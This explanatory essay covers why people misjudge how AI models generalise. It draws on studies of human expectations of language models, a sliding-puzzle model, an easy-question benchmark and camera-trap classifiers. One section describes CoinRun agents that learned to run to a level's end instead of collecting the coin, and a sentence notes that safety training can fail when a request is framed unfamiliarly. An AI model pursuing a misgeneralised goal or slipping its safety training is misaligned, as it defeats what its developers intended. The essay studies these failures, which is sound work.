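### One answer and a guess about the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how such expectations change. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question $x$ correctly, then saw the model's answer to another question $x'$ and could revise the estimate. The change in belief is

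$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x),$$

where $b(x)$ is the first estimate and $b(x \mid x')$ the revised one. The researchers call the rule that leads from an observed answer to a new expectation the human generalisation function. They did not name the model, so its reputation could not affect the estimates.

The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law and chemistry to puzzles chosen because language models did poorly on them. In a pilot survey with random pairs of questions, people usually did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore ran the main survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples this way.

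BERT's predictions show that people revise their beliefs in a regular way. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model had answered $x'$ correctly. BERT also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average chances of 46% and 32% for random pairs. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour was unlikely to change expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to.

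The pilot result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about correlated abilities. Someone who thought that all of a model's abilities were correlated should revise their beliefs about the model after almost any answer, yet most people did not. A single answer may have been too little evidence to change their minds, or they may have judged many of the pairs unrelated.

### When a more capable model does worse

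When users choose what to ask a model, its accuracy in use depends on their expectations as well as its abilities. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose users see that the first model is limited and ask it only arithmetic questions, but conclude that the second can do any mathematics and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question. The first model is then right every time, while the second, though more capable, is right two-thirds of the time.

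Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two imperfect models where one can answer everything the other can and neither is always wrong. The proof allows users to choose questions as badly as necessary, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often it does. To estimate the effect in real models, they scored how well people's expectations matched eight models' answers. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is the belief that the answer will be right, each question contributes

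$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

They add up these contributions and divide by the highest possible total. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to doubting the answers that turn out wrong. Each value of $\alpha$ corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so the threshold is 50% for $\alpha = 1$ and 99% for $\alpha = 99$.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
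|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people may use them where they fail. This is probably because GPT-4 answers more of the observed questions correctly, which raises expectations for all the others, including those it will get wrong.

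This summary overstates the reversal. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that were wrong. The figures imply that average belief in those answers was a little over 60% for GPT-4 and only slightly lower for Alpaca, a much weaker model. With 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, a difference that small could be partly chance, though Vafa and colleagues report a similar pattern with another measure. The beliefs were also BERT's estimates of what people would think. The score covers all the sampled questions, whereas a user with a 99% threshold would rely on the model for very few of them. There is better evidence that people had too much faith in the wrong answers of every model tested.

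Llama-2 correctly worked out where a football player ended up after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded problem, which it got wrong. In another mismatch, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed at a basic sum. These examples date from 2024, and Vafa and colleagues point out that expectations may change as people learn more about models.

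Researchers can make the same mistake. Some social scientists use language models in place of human participants because the models' answers in known experiments resemble people's. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns that this resemblance can lead researchers to expect a model to generalise to related tasks as people do. It cites a 2025 review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's on scenarios new to the models.

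### Jagged intelligence in a sliding puzzle

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for a mix of very strong and very weak abilities with a hard-to-predict boundary between them. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, he contrasted this in 2024 with human abilities, which tend to improve together from birth to adulthood. In one of the article's examples, a software engineer told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, and they told him to walk.

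Outsiders can't easily find out why a large commercial model makes such a mistake, because they don't know its training data. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. The puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty space in a four-by-four grid, and the player slides tiles into the space until they are in order. Bhatia wrote each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols of a sentence give the starting board, the next ones give the tiles that move, and a full stop marks the end. If only tile 15 is out of place, the right continuation is "15" and a full stop.

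A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in the solutions. Bhatia then tested it on 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. It solved 2,998 of them, nearly always with the same moves as the conventional program. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it could not have memorised the answers.

Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. The model made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce the full stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

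The cause was how Bhatia had chosen the training boards. Most random boards are at least 30 moves from the solution, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves. A million random boards would therefore probably include none that easy. People usually learn easy cases first, but the model had probably never started from one.

However, the model had handled nearly solved boards in another form. Every solution of a scrambled board passes through a position one move from the end, and the model made the right last move in 2,998 of its 3,000 tests. In those tests, the starting board and a long list of moves implied the position, whereas the sixteen opening symbols of the easy puzzle gave it directly. A person would see the same arrangement of tiles either way, so this is also a small example of Claim B, that models fail on rewritten tasks that people treat as the same. Similarly, the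 taxi network allowed different onward routes from the same intersection depending on how the taxi had got there.

Bhatia's model shows how a system can, for understandable reasons, do very well on hard cases and very badly on easy ones. It is not evidence about how often large models fail like this, because they train on far more varied data, including many easy problems.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

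*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a technical report that Google DeepMind released in November, tests 18 large models on 544 easy questions, arranged in groups of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

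The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and could solve every group when one success in several attempts was enough. On a stricter score, which required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and related prompts, the same five models averaged 85.8% and the best reached 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the best as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less on visual tasks than on text and symbolic ones.

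Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a model that made errors at random and was right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for models than a random selection of easy questions would be. Each group started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and reviewers found that failure shocking. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* adds that leading models had improved significantly on the test in the previous six months.

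Consistency on repeated questions is different from out-of-distribution robustness. A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. It can also be perfectly consistent and still fail when the input changes. If Bhatia's model always picks its most probable move, it will fail on the one-move board in the same way every time. The related prompts in each group come closer to testing robustness, but a related prompt may be a new problem with a new answer, and an easy question about a neon sign may resemble a model's training data.

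### Running past the coin

Observers can also be wrong about what goal a system has learned. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2018 to test whether agents trained on some levels could play others, and found that the agents could if they had trained on enough levels.

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents on video-game levels where the coin was always at the far right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had always earned the same reward, so training hadn't favoured the intended goal over the other. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training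 levels, the agents missed it less often.

This kind of error is harder to notice than the sliding-puzzle model's illegal moves. When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that has learned to reach the end can look the same as one that has learned to collect coins. Someone who watched the agent play dozens of new levels like this would have good evidence that its skill carried over, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it had learned to collect coins. Safety training can also fail to carry over when a request is presented in an unfamiliar way.

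### Camera traps in a new place

Mistaken expectations cause practical problems in ecology, where researchers use image models to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) cites a network that Tabak and colleagues trained on more than three million of these photographs from 18 studies across the United States. The network was about 97% accurate on data like its training set, but as little as 36% accurate on other datasets from the same region. An ecologist who relied on the 97% figure would expect about 30 errors in a thousand photographs, but would get about 640 on the worst dataset.

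According to GeekWeek's *Złudzenie inteligencji. Modele AI nie radzą sobie w prawdziwym świecie*, Murray warned that a wildlife model can work badly and still appear very confident, and that it may give the user no warning when an input is unfamiliar. O'Shea-Wheller added that people sometimes notice the failure only after considerable damage.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray attribute some of the trouble to the assumption that a vision model given enough examples will grasp the concept behind them, as a person would. They also suggest that most current measures of whether a model will transfer are severely misleading outside tightly limited settings. Their short article argues from selected cases and doesn't survey how often transfer fails, so it doesn't establish this broader claim. *Accuracy on the Line* found that models that do better on familiar data often do better on unfamiliar data too.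 But an ecologist could use even a reliable ranking only to choose which model to try first, not to predict how many deer it will miss at a particular site.

### What a sound test reports

An accurate score can still mislead people. Bhatia's figure of 99.9% holds for random boards, but a reader may take it as a score for the 15 puzzle in general. Researchers should therefore report which changes the test covered, such as new cameras, quarter-turns or random names, and whether the training data contained them. If nobody outside the company knows, they should report that too. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray also want researchers to publish their test images and state the conditions under which they expect the accuracy to hold.

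The report should also show how the model does on the worst version of each problem, not only on average. Orbit correctness, which Atta-Duncan used for equal quantities, does this. Suppose two models each try ten problems in five versions. One fails every version of a single problem, and the other fails one version of each of five problems. Both average 90% accuracy, but orbit correctness is 90% for the first and 50% for the second. A user who knows which problem the first model fails can avoid it, while a user of the second has to worry about the wording of half the problems.

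Random errors also lower orbit correctness, so the experimenter should ask each question in its original wording as many times as there are versions. Suppose a model is right on all five repetitions for 88% of problems and on all five versions for 70%. The change of presentation then accounts for roughly the 18-point difference. Without the repetitions, a reader might attribute all 30 lost points to the presentation.

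To claim that only models fail in these ways, researchers also need results from people who attempted the same versions under comparable conditions. If people will decide where to use the model, a survey like the one by Vafa and colleagues would be useful. Participants could see a sample of the model's answers and predict which other versions it will get right. A model with a few weaknesses that users can foresee may be safer than a slightly more accurate one whose failures surprise them.

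Finally, there is no good substitute for testing a model where it will be used. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend online tools that let people run a model on their own labelled images before they adopt it. The number of images matters, because a model with error rate $p$ makes no mistakes on $n$ independent cases with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 100 photographs without an error are still compatible with an error rate of about 3%. Twenty frames of the same deer do not count as twenty independent cases. The result also applies only while new photographs resemble the ones tested, so an ecologist who installs a different camera, or whose site is under snow for the first time, has to test the model again.
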